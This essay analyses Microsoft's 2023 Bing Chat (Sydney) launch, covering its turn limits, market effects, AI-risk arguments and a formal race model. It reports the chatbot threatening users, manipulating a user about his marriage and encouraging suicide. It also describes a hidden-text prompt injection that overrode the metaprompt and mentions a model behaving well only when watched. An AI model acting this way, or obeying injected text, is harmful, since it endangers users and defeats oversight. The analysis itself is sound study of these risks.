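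On the same day, Kevin Scott told Roose that Microsoft might experiment with shorter conversations, according to Mollman (2023) in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*. Roose's column appeared on 16 February, and on 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the conversation and start a new topic.

The session limit restricted how much text the model had to continue. With only five turns, the metaprompt remained a large part of that text, and a quarrel had little time to escalate. Roose could not have reached the declaration of love, which came in reply to his 44th message, and the *Avatar* quarrel would have ended less than halfway through. But the limit could not prevent a hostile first reply, which is apparently what Marvin von Hagen got. The daily limit had even less effect on the chatbot's behaviour,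 since each session already started afresh. It mainly slowed down people who repeatedly tried to get strange replies.

Testers noticed another change that Microsoft had left out of its announcement. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that Bing Chat would no longer discuss itself. It now answered many questions with a stock reply, quoted in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), that it preferred "not to continue this conversation" and was still learning. Microsoft had reportedly rewritten the metaprompt to tell the chatbot not to discuss life, existence or sentience, and to end the conversation if it disagreed with the user.

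The instruction about disagreement came closest to addressing the fault, because the *Avatar* quarrel had started with a correction, but it was a crude fix. Microsoft had instructed the chatbot to end the conversation before an argument started, which did not make it better at admitting mistakes. A user who pointed out a wrong date would no longer be insulted, but would not get the right date either.

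None of these measures changed the model itself. The limit shortened its input, the new instructions altered that input, and the filters acted on what people typed or on the model's output. Some users could still bring out the Sydney persona with specially written prompts. Cristiano Giardina built a website called Bring Sydney Back with text that was hidden from human visitors but readable by Bing Chat. That text overrode the metaprompt.

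### From five turns to thirty

The five-turn limit lasted four days. On 21 February Mehdi's team raised it to six, saying that many users wanted longer chats back, and promised further increases. The team also said that ordinary searches would soon stop counting towards the daily total. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) covered the later increases through March, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported the one Jordi Ribas announced on 1 June.

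| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 25 March | 20, after a step at 15 | 200, after a step at 150 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) quoted Mikhail Parakhin on a "regression" that had cut the limit from eight turns per session to six. When Microsoft raised the limit to ten on 8 March, Mehdi credited "steady progress with quality of experience".

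In February Microsoft had said that trouble began in sessions of 15 or more questions. By 25 March it was allowing 20 per session. If the session limit had been all that restrained Sydney, raising it should have brought back quarrels like the one about *Avatar*, yet no comparable wave of published threats followed that spring. Reporters may have lost interest, and the new instructions may have cut many arguments short, but Microsoft had probably also improved the underlying system.

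gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes one change that may have helped. In long sessions, the model sometimes could not tell its own answers from search results or the user's messages, so Microsoft added tags that helped it track who had said what. A language model receives all of this as one run of text, so if a label is missing or weak, it could easily treat an accusation in a news story as part of the conversation. The tags would reduce that confusion without retraining. This fits Microsoft's statement that long sessions "confuse" the model, but tags alone would not make it more polite to a user it had understood.

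Microsoft may have changed the model too. On 21 February, Mehdi's team wrote that it was continuing to make "improvements in the model", but didn't say what they were. Bing Chat was also running an early version of GPT-4 when OpenAI finished its own version in March, and Microsoft could have adopted some of OpenAI's later work. Outsiders can't separate these explanations, because Microsoft changed several things at once and never published how often hostile replies occurred before and after the changes.

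Around the start of March, Microsoft added three conversation styles. Precise gave shorter answers that kept closer to search, Creative gave longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced fell between them. A counter under each reply showed how many turns were left. The styles let Microsoft offer the chattier behaviour to people who wanted it while keeping ordinary searchers away from it. That made an unpleasant surprise less likely, but it didn't stop enthusiasts from seeking out Sydney in Creative mode, which they continued to do until Microsoft removed the style switch in August 2024.

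In the same update Microsoft wrote that it had improved behaviours that "unnecessarily constrained responses or made them appear defensive or adversarial". It is unclear whether this refers to the threats of mid-February, as "adversarial" suggests, or to the refusals Microsoft had introduced to stop them, as "constrained" suggests. Two weeks after imposing its emergency restrictions, the company was evidently already trying to correct excessive caution.

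Microsoft explained in its April paper on Bing's safety measures that when a filter flagged a message or an answer, Bing could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. People also had to sign in with a Microsoft account, which discouraged abuse because the company could act against the account's owner. Microsoft still listed the turn limit as its remedy for conversational drift and said it was evaluating other remedies.

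By September the limit, which Microsoft had introduced because its chatbot was threatening people, had become a way of managing traffic. Parakhin called it "more of a bot throttling mechanism", according to Search Engine Roundtable, and a reminder to start again when the topic changed. He explained that Microsoft could have detected a change of topic automatically, but that this would have required another call to the model and made the service slower.

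### More people and more uses

In the April paper, Microsoft said it used the waitlist to "try to mitigate emerging issues before broader release". That is a reasonable standard, and readers can check whether the company kept to it using Microsoft's own dates.

Microsoft released the mobile apps and the Skype version on 22 February, five days after it imposed the first limits and one day after it began to loosen them. Skype had more than 36 million daily users, and Microsoft suggested that people in the preview add the chatbot to group conversations with friends and family. This was a new setting for the chatbot, whose replies depended heavily on what users typed, and several people would now be typing. Fortune (2023) noted that Microsoft had curbed Bing Chat's emotional language mostly by limiting the length and time of conversations. Microsoft was therefore widening access while relying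 on a stopgap that had been in place for less than a week.

Microsoft soon announced that it was also bringing Bing to the Windows 11 taskbar, which Microsoft (2023) said reached over half a billion customers a month. On 16 March, less than a month after the first limits, it presented an assistant for Word, Excel and its other office programs. The assistant was based on the same family of models as Bing. On 4 May Microsoft ended the waitlist, so anyone with a Microsoft account could sign in and chat.

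In the May announcement, Microsoft also promised plug-ins that would connect Bing Chat to outside services, such as the restaurant site OpenTable for booking a table. Microsoft's browser would soon be able to find a film and start playing it on request. Sydney had done little harm in February partly because it could not act on its threats. Booking a restaurant is fairly harmless, but the new features began to remove that protection by letting the chatbot take actions.

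Microsoft was also exploring ways to bring the context of earlier chats into new ones. In February it had told users to clear the context because too much of it confused the model. Three months later it was promoting the chatbot's ability to remember more. The reversal may have been justified if the tags and other repairs had worked, but Microsoft published no test results to support it.

### How executives explained the episode

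Microsoft's executives presented the failures as the kind of problem a preview was meant to uncover. Scott told Roose that theirs was "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having" and that he was glad it was happening in the open. Mehdi told NPR that the company had no regrets about releasing the chatbot, because it could learn only so much in a laboratory. Mehdi's team made a slightly weaker claim in its post of 21 February, writing that such long and intricate sessions were not something it "would typically find with internal testing".

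That wording concedes more than Scott's "impossible", since Microsoft decided what its testers did.

Mehdi also told NPR, in the broadcast carried by WFAE (2023), that Microsoft "didn't quite predict that people would use the technology in this way", and then that it had "absolutely" expected to find a handful of scenarios that went wrong. These answers seem to conflict, but both can be true, since a company may expect trouble without knowing what kind. A company in that position, however, has good reason to start with tight limits and relax them as it learns. Microsoft started with unlimited sessions and imposed limits after newspapers had found the problem.

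Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted part of Microsoft's case. He told NPR that a company trying to anticipate every interaction might take so long that competitors would undercut it, and that it was very unclear where to draw the line. But he thought Microsoft had drawn it in the wrong place, and called the launch "not a responsible way" to release a product to so many people. The session limit supports his criticism, since Microsoft had it working within days of deciding it was necessary.

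By May, Scott was relaxed enough about the episode to suggest in an interview with The Verge that Sydney might come back, as OnMSFT's *Sydney, Microsoft's infamously unpredictable chatbot, could make a comeback* (2023) reported. Sarah Bird was more guarded, telling the Israeli technology site CTech in *Bird's eye view* that Bing's AI still made mistakes and that her team tried to minimize them.

### The users who wanted Sydney back

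Many of the loudest complaints Microsoft received after 17 February were about the new restrictions on the chatbot. Ars Technica's *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* (2023) took the word "lobotomized" from angry users. Some called the restricted chatbot useless. A few believed, without good evidence, that Sydney had been a conscious being and that Microsoft had damaged its mind. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good* raised the concern that the company was making its product worse in its hurry to repair it.

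Some of these complaints were fair, because the five-turn limit also interrupted people who were planning a holiday or working through code, most of whom had never seen the chatbot make a threat. But the complaints came from early testers, many of whom had joined the preview because they wanted to play with a new kind of machine. People who found the chatbot frightening could stop using it, and would not have been on Reddit asking for its return.

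Futurism wasn't surprised by the restrictions, since a search tool that talks about harming people is bad for business. But Bing's most enthusiastic users wanted freer conversation, and Mehdi's team cited their feedback when it began to loosen the limits after four days. This commercial pressure would have existed even if Google had never announced Bard.

### The end of the ethics and society team

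On 6 March, while Microsoft was still raising the limits, John Montgomery told the ethics and society team that the company was eliminating their jobs. About seven people were left on the team after the cuts of October 2022. Platformer broke the news a week later and reported that the decision was part of a round of layoffs that affected 10,000 Microsoft employees.

Microsoft replied that it remained committed to developing AI safely. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. It also thanked the team for its "trailblazing" work. The reply was accurate as far as anyone can tell. Seven people were a small part of Microsoft's responsible-AI staff, and the April paper still credited the Office of Responsible AI, Microsoft's researchers and Aether, an internal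 advisory committee on AI ethics.

Microsoft lost the ethics and society team's direct work with the engineers building the chatbot, which was different from the Office of Responsible AI's job of writing principles. Other staff may have taken over the team's work, but Microsoft did not identify them.

There is no evidence that Microsoft closed the team because of Sydney or to silence criticism of the launch. Montgomery had begun shrinking it five months earlier, and the layoffs reached far beyond AI. Still, a month after its chatbot had threatened users in public, Microsoft did not think it needed to keep seven specialists who had been working on that chatbot, even though they would have cost very little.

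### February 2024

Similar replies appeared again a year after the launch. Users of Copilot, as Microsoft now called the product, published conversations in which it claimed to be a powerful being that people had to obey and threatened those who refused. Many recognised the style and said Sydney had returned. In other exchanges, people mentioned suicide and Copilot responded callously or encouraged it. These replies were worse than almost anything from the previous February.

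Microsoft investigated and strengthened its filters. It said that people had deliberately written prompts to get around its safety systems, and that this was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". That was largely right about the domineering persona, because users were sharing a prompt that asked for it. The defence is weaker for the answers about suicide. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had posted one of those exchanges, denied using any trick, and a person in distress might well write a prompt the company did not intend.

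The recurrence does not prove that the same fault had survived. Microsoft had changed the product many times in a year and had probably changed the model, and by 2024 people knew they could coax most chatbots into an ugly role. In February 2023 some users had received hostile replies merely for correcting a mistake, and the published cases from 2024 include little of that. Microsoft had apparently made Sydney much rarer in ordinary use, but the model could still produce the behaviour, and Microsoft relied on filters to catch it.

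### Did the market punish or reward Microsoft?

In early March 2023 Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. Mehdi wrote that "it feels good to be at the dance!", echoing Nadella's challenge to Google. He credited the chatbot with only "a little bit of a boost" after years of steady growth. About a third of the preview's daily users chatted on a given day. If the preview had three million daily users, about one million of them would have used the chatbot each day, or 1% of Bing's users.

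Use of the chatbot grew fast. Microsoft counted 45 million chats by 8 March and more than half a billion by 4 May, so about nine-tenths came after the worst publicity. Daily installations of the Bing app had quadrupled since the launch. Judging by these counts, which are the company's own, Sydney did not scare the public away. The notoriety may even have helped, since millions of people who had never thought about Bing now knew that it had a chatbot.

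Bing took very little of this growth from Google. StatCounter, which estimates market share from the search engines people use to reach a large sample of websites, estimated that Bing had about 3% of the world's searches in January 2023 and about the same in July. Microsoft had claimed in May that its share was growing, but gave no number. Bing ended the year at 3.4% and had about 4% in 2025, while Google still had around 90%. StatCounter's method misses people who read an answer in a chat and never click through to a website, so it may understate Bing's gains, though it would understate Google's AI answers in the same way.

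A gain of one percentage point matters, since Microsoft had valued each point at $2 billion a year. But it took more than two years, and Microsoft was also promoting Bing through Windows and its browser, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the chatbot.

Nadella explained the poor result under oath on 2 October 2023, as a witness for the American government in its antitrust case against Google. He testified that people search with Google out of habit, that its default position on phones and browsers was extremely hard to overcome, and that AI might strengthen its position because Google could afford exclusive deals for the material used to train models. He attributed his February talk of making Google dance to the "exuberance" of a company with about 3% of the market. Microsoft stood to gain if the court ruled against Google, so he had reason to make Google sound unbeatable. But StatCounter's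 figures support his main point that Bing Chat had barely changed market shares after eight months.

Investors did not hold Sydney against Microsoft for long. The company's share price rose by more than half during 2023, mostly for reasons that had little to do with Bing, such as demand for its cloud services and the expectation, which the launch had helped create, that it would profit from OpenAI's models across its business. Microsoft took little of the search market from Google, but it became known as the large technology company that had moved first on AI, and it kept that reputation despite Sydney's threats to users.

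## How did AI-risk pessimists use the episode, and does their argument work?

The pessimists' best-known comment on the launch was about Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, not Sydney's threats. On 29 March 2023, TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He expected a superhumanly intelligent AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone on Earth. He quoted Nadella's wish to make Google dance and wrote, "This is not how the CEO of Microsoft talks in a sane world."

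Yudkowsky thought the remark exposed a gap between how seriously people took the problem and how seriously they should have been taking it for 30 years. An open letter had just asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He hadn't signed it, because he thought six months was far too short to close that gap. He did not expect the companies to stop by themselves. Many researchers, he said, foresaw a catastrophe but kept working because they believed that others would carry on if they quit. He called this the industry's "collective action problem". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and thought governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres.

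Nadella's remark can't support all of this. He was talking about the search market, and an executive who jokes about taking customers from Google may still be careful with something he believes could kill people. The remark does support the narrower claim that the head of one of the companies closest to advanced AI was treating its development as an ordinary commercial contest.

Yudkowsky had reacted to the chatbot itself six weeks earlier. In a tweet of 15 February, which the newsletter Everyday AI reprinted, he recalled people assuring him that "sensible makers" would never connect an AI to the internet once it showed signs of agency or might see humans as threats. Instead, he joked, somebody had decided it would make a great search engine. The joke is a little unfair, since Microsoft had connected the model to Bing before the public saw it threaten anyone. But its threats were public by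 15 February, when it was still searching the web with no limit on conversation length.

### Evidence about alignment and evidence about companies

Other pessimists did write about Sydney's behaviour, but several of them were making a point about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Alignment could be very hard even if every company were careful. In his post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, for example, Evan Hubinger blamed poor fine-tuning, and possibly the model's size, without mentioning Google or the launch date.

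Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the same point further in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 at a hearing on principles for regulating AI (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). He argued that people choose their words to serve goals, such as winning an argument or persuading someone to marry them. A model that learns to imitate human writing may therefore learn to pursue those goals too, each as a separate "mode" that something in a conversation can switch on. He thought Kevin Roose had typed something that activated a "marry me" goal, which the chatbot then pursued even when Roose changed the subject. Russell called Microsoft's five-turn limit "panicked", but his point was that nobody can tell what objectives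 a language model has acquired.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that the published examples showed misalignment. In remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #1*, he pointed out that a model can produce the sentence "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without any part of it planning to kill anyone. Better evidence would be text that caused harm, or that the model had optimised to cause harm. Most of Sydney's threats don't meet this standard, because the chatbot had no means of carrying them out. Its attempt to talk Roose out of his marriage comes closer, because the attempt was itself the harmful act, although it was very unpersuasive.

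The two readings also compete. A pessimist can believe both that alignment is hard and that companies are reckless, but cannot give Sydney full weight as evidence for both. If Microsoft left out training that was known to work, as Gwern Branwen conjectured, then the company was reckless and the training method is not to blame. If Microsoft did train the model properly and it still threatened people, alignment looks harder and Microsoft looks less careless. One commenter on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* offered the first possibility as good news, because Sydney would then be no evidence that human-feedback training fails in larger models. Branwen replied that users had already shown the method's weaknesses by getting ChatGPT to break its rules.

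Branwen concluded that Microsoft was to blame. After the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned the company, he wrote in the same thread that "large tech companies will ignore explicit warnings about dangerous behavior" from the people who built a system, even when a partial solution exists. This claim generalises broadly from one company and one anonymous report.

Mowshowitz drew a similar lesson within two weeks of the launch. He summed up Microsoft's attitude as "get this out the door first no matter what it takes" and wrote that people had been warning about such a race for years. He thought their prediction was now coming true, with stakes "much lower than they would be for AGI", and did not find this encouraging. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do at least as well as people at nearly everything.)

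Connor Leahy, chief executive of the London AI-safety company Conjecture, made both points in TIME's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023). On alignment, he said that human-feedback training puts "a nice little mask" on a system that is still alien underneath. He also called Sydney "a warning shot" and expected more such systems "because there is a race ongoing". He did not think Bing Chat itself was a reason to panic, but he said it was the type of system he expected to become "existentially dangerous".

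Holden Karnofsky made a more careful argument in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* He thought the chatbot posed no risk of global catastrophe and that its strange behaviour might be straightforward to fix. But he warned that companies were racing to build ever larger "digital brains" without knowing what went on inside them. If attitudes and market dynamics stayed the same, he wrote, minds powerful enough to defeat humanity "could end up rushed to customers in a mad dash to capture market share".

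### The argument in four steps

Mowshowitz and Karnofsky were writing blog posts, and neither set out the argument about competition formally. Reduced to its parts, it goes like this:

1. Microsoft had reason to be cautious with Bing Chat.
2. Competition outweighed that reason.
3. Companies will face the same incentives when a mistake could be catastrophic.
4. So caution will lose then too.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because the balance between competition and caution can change. If the pressure to compete stays the same while the danger grows, a company that was careless with a chatbot may still be careful with something that could kill its own staff. The argument must also assume either that the pressure will grow along with the danger or that companies will not recognise the danger in time.

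### A model of a race

The best-known theoretical case for expecting competition to make AI developers less cautious is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013, ten years before Bing Chat. In their model, several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

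A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore overtakes if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

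With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the follower can beat a leader who takes every precaution by setting its own safety level just under 0.7. Winning is then worth about 0.7 to the follower and losing only 0.4, so it overtakes. If the leader cuts its safety to 0.5, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2 and losing would be worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake. The leader wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

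Both teams would have preferred that the same team win but take full precautions. The leader would have got 1 instead of 0.5, and the follower 0.4 instead of 0.2. They miss this outcome because the leader cannot trust the follower to hold back, which is the kind of collective action problem Yudkowsky described. The table gives the leader's safety level for other values.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
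|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 83% |

A race is more dangerous if the teams are close in capability or hostile to each other. Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.6, teams that know neither capability each choose a safety level of about 0.83, which leaves a 17% chance of disaster. If they know both capabilities before choosing, the average chance is 48%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut its precautions heavily.

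Microsoft's launch resembles this model only loosely. The model has one prize and one disaster, which ruins everyone. In February 2023, Google could launch second and still keep nearly all its users, and Sydney's threats did Google no harm. Microsoft could also repair Bing Chat after the launch, whereas a team in the model gets one attempt. The most important difference is that the teams in the model know how much risk they are taking, while Microsoft's executives say that Sydney surprised them. The model explains how sensible people could race towards a disaster that none of them wants, but the Bing Chat launch did not test it.

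### Did Microsoft have reason for caution?

Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?* (22 February 2023), thought the alarm over Sydney was out of proportion. Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, disclosed that he was working with OpenAI on safety at the time. He listed the worst harms so far as cheating on term papers, emotional distress and "future shock", and noted that ChatGPT had killed nobody. He asked whether curiosity should outweigh fear until AI had done, say, 0.001% of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He wanted to reserve the phrase "dangerous alignment failure" for cases where somebody is actually harmed.

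His test works better for deciding whether to withdraw a product than for deciding how carefully to prepare one. Nobody can count the injuries from a chatbot before its launch, so a company has to act on what it can reasonably expect. Microsoft had its experience with Tay and, reportedly, a warning from OpenAI that the model would give strange replies. It could also have launched with a session limit, a precaution so easy to take that even a fairly small harm would justify it.

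Microsoft had a reason for caution, but a weak one. Mowshowitz, who was far more worried about AI than Aaronson, guessed that the people responsible had asked themselves what was the worst that could happen and had "correctly realized there would be minimal real world damage". Competition outweighed this reason, but even mild competition could have done so, so the launch is weak evidence of how strong the competition was.

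### Did competition outweigh it?

Branwen's original comment, which Mowshowitz quoted at length in *AI #1*, described the launch as a race to meet a "hard deadline" of releasing Sydney just before Google announced its own chatbot. He imagined an engineer with two months to ship GPT-4 to millions of people or lose his job. Such an engineer would avoid anything technically risky, including human-feedback training, which is complicated and easy to get wrong. Branwen took the fact that Microsoft had not shut the chatbot down as further proof of "intense pressure" from the top.

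Microsoft's failure to shut the chatbot down proves little. A company might keep a faulty product running because it thinks the faults are rare and can be fixed, or because users like the product, and Microsoft said all of these things. The two-month timeline is also doubtful. Branwen conceded in a footnote that Nadella had seen the model in the summer of 2022, which would have given Microsoft about six months, and supposed that Bing's chatbot had been an ordinary project until ChatGPT made it urgent. The evidence on the launch date supports the smaller claim that Microsoft moved its event forward by two or three weeks because of Google and would probably have missed the fault anyway.

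"Outweighed" also suggests that somebody weighed the two. The executive in charge of Bing said he had not known the chatbot could behave like this, and no reporter has described a meeting at which Microsoft considered the threats and decided that beating Google mattered more. OpenAI's warning is the best evidence that somebody told Microsoft about the problem before the launch. If the warning was as explicit as the Journal reported, competition probably contributed to Microsoft's decision to launch anyway. Without the warning, the evidence shows only that Microsoft was in a hurry and did not look hard enough for problems, which is worrying for a different reason.

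Another objection is that Microsoft was in an unusual position. Bing had only about 3% of the search market, so winning one percentage point from Google would make it a third larger, and a failure could do Microsoft very little harm. Branwen's account implies the same thing, since he thought Microsoft would win by destroying Google's profits from search advertising, whether or not Bing made much money. On this view, the launch shows how a challenger behaves, and a company with most of the market would be more careful.

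The race model contains a good reply. In the model, a follower's willingness to gamble forces the leader to cut its precautions, so one reckless challenger is enough to endanger everybody. Nadella was openly trying to provoke Google into moving. Bing Chat cannot show whether leaders do lower their standards in response, which would take evidence about Google and other companies. Microsoft was also risking more than Bing. It put its own name on the chatbot even though it sold software to governments and most large businesses, which had to trust it.

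The challenger objection may also matter less for the most advanced AI than it did for search. Google had a business to defend, built over two decades. If a technology creates a new market, no company starts with 90% of it, so each may behave like a challenger.

### Will the incentives be the same when the stakes are higher?

A search chatbot that insults people is a minor hazard, so it warrants far less caution than a nuclear reactor. Someone who believes that companies take more care when the danger is greater could have predicted a sloppy launch for Bing Chat and still expect a careful one for a system that might kill people.

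The episode should only slightly change the mind of anyone who would have expected something like Sydney whether or not companies take more care as the danger grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a person thinks companies are equally likely to race however great the danger or to take more care as it grows. Suppose also that a failure like Bing's has a 90% chance of happening if companies will race regardless and a 60% chance if they will take more care, because even careful companies are lax about chatbots. After learning of the episode, the person should raise the probability that companies will race regardless from 50% to 60%.

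The race model makes the same objection more precise. Armstrong and his colleagues fixed the value of a disaster at 0. If its value is −*D* instead, the same reasoning gives the leader a safety level of Δ(1 + *D*)/*e*, again capped at 1. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, valuing a disaster at −1 raises the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 1, which eliminates the danger. Higher stakes therefore make the teams more careful if the disaster gets worse and nothing else changes.

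But the prize may grow as well. A company that expected the first very powerful AI to dominate the world economy, or that feared a hostile rival would get it, would mind losing far more than Microsoft minded having a small share of search. If the gap between winning and losing grows as fast as the gap between winning and disaster, the extra caution disappears and the teams are back at 50%. The pessimists' third step is therefore a claim about the ratio between these two gaps. We can't estimate that ratio for very powerful AI from the Bing Chat launch, where the prize was modest and the disaster trivial.

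The pessimists' stronger reply is that companies may not know when the stakes have risen. Yudkowsky wrote that the important thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing. Bing Chat offers some support for this. Despite a large responsible-AI staff, a written standard and months of testing, Microsoft did not know that its product would threaten people. A company that adjusts its care to the danger has to estimate the danger first, and Microsoft got a much easier estimate wrong.

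Even people who think hard about the danger disagree widely about its size. Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 2% if humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions. A reader replied that nobody could reasonably put the actual risk below about 30%. If the leaders of competing companies disagree by that much, the most optimistic will spend the least on safety and, when the companies are otherwise equal, will finish first. The winner is then likely to be someone who has underestimated the risk. In the race model, all the teams know the true odds, so adding this disagreement strengthens the pessimists' case.

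If Microsoft did skip the joint safety board for its disputed test in India, one can excuse that as a proportionate response to a small risk. But a company cannot easily build a reliable habit of review if it skips review whenever the risk seems small, because part of the purpose of review is to find out whether the risk is small. Rosie Campbell raised this worry when she testified, and it doesn't depend on any analogy between a chatbot and a superhuman AI.

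### Can companies learn in time?

A week after Microsoft imposed the five-turn limit, Sam Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which gave OpenAI's general answer to people who wanted it to stop releasing its models. He argued that a gradual transition to powerful AI is safer than a sudden one. In his view, releasing steadily more capable systems gives people and governments time to adapt and lets developers learn from mistakes while the mistakes are small. If companies kept everything in the laboratory until it was perfect, the world would face a very powerful system with no experience of weaker ones. Altman also wrote that the balance of benefits and dangers might shift, and that OpenAI would then change its release policy.

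Bing Chat supports this policy fairly well. Within two weeks, the public learned that a chatbot could become hostile to its users, Microsoft learned that long sessions needed limits, and nobody was seriously hurt. Some people who worried about AI risk saw it the same way. A contributor to *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a great educational lesson", because the chatbot could not do much harm but plainly behaved as though it would if it could. Mowshowitz hoped that it might serve as a fire alarm. He wrote that Microsoft could still have switched Bing Chat off if it had somehow begun hunting down its users.

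Yudkowsky's article identifies the most serious weakness of iterative deployment. Engineers learn from failures because they survive them, but if the first serious failure of a superhuman AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it. Iterative deployment can prepare people for that failure only if weaker systems fail in the same ways as the dangerous one. Sydney's failures were obvious, but a system that had learned to behave well while people were watching would look like a success under the same policy until it failed with serious consequences.

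A milder worry is that companies will learn the wrong lesson. Karnofsky expected Microsoft to make Bing Chat behave less strangely, which it did, and warned that the improvement "might even provide false reassurance". Another contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion imagined people responding to future concerns about misaligned AI by saying that Microsoft had already dealt with the problem. Microsoft's fixes were largely limits, filters and instructions, which did not clarify why the model had behaved as it did.

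Aaronson feared the opposite reaction. If safety researchers treated every rude chatbot as a dangerous failure, he thought, the public would soon stop taking "AI safety" seriously. He compared them with the anti-nuclear campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s, who felt certain that they were saving the world but left it burning more fossil fuel. A later comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* also used nuclear power as an example. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, yet the accident caused an enormous backlash, while most people have never heard of several worse ones. The commenter concluded that people decide afterwards whether an event was a "warning shot". Leahy called the Sydney episode one, but someone else could call it a small bug that Microsoft fixed in a few days, and the facts fit either description.

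That is a problem for anyone who relies on frightening incidents to make companies careful. Mowshowitz wanted investors to punish companies that released untested systems, but Microsoft's shares fell by only about 5% between 14 and 17 February, from $272 to $258, and were still up 11% for the month. Google's shares had fallen by about 10% after Bard made a factual error, a stronger reaction than the one to Bing's threats against people.

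None of this makes the fourth step inevitable, and not all the pessimists said it was. Karnofsky wrote that powerful systems "could" be rushed to customers, and only if attitudes and market dynamics did not change. Yudkowsky was much gloomier, but his proposed ban on large training runs would make sense only if governments could change what companies do. Russell proposed safety requirements and the removal from the market of products that violated them. In the race model, such rules would work by reducing the value of finishing first with an unsafe system. The table shows a smaller version of the same change, in which reducing enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero without either team becoming more capable or virtuous.

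## Do other AI launches show the same pattern?

The race model predicts that when one company hurries, its rivals become less careful too. Google's chatbot, Bard, is the obvious test, because Satya Nadella had openly set out to provoke Google. The other cases, from 2016 to late 2026, help separate competition from plain carelessness. For each, it is useful to know whether rivals were pressing the company, whether anyone had warned it, how it responded and what happened next.

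### Google's response

The New York Times reported in an April 2023 investigation of Google and Microsoft that Google had announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release. But after ChatGPT came out, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives who reviewed new technology that chief executive Sundar Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI, and that they should speed up their work.

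In March 2023 two Google reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to two people familiar with the process, their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added some risks to the document. Google opened Bard to the public that month.

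Bard fits the pessimists' argument better than Bing Chat does. Google's reviewers reportedly asked the company to stop the launch because of the chatbot's behaviour, after a rival's product had led Google to change its priorities. Gennai disputes part of this account, but not that she edited the document. Nobody has found a Microsoft document in which a reviewer made the same request about the February launch.

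However, it was OpenAI that changed Google's mind. Walker's instruction came after ChatGPT's launch, and Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft presented Bing Chat. Bing's effect on Google came later and was mostly commercial. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that Google employees had been shocked to learn that Samsung was considering making Bing the default search engine on its phones, which put about $3 billion of Google's annual revenue at risk. Google ended Bard's waitlist on 10 May, six days after Microsoft ended Bing Chat's.

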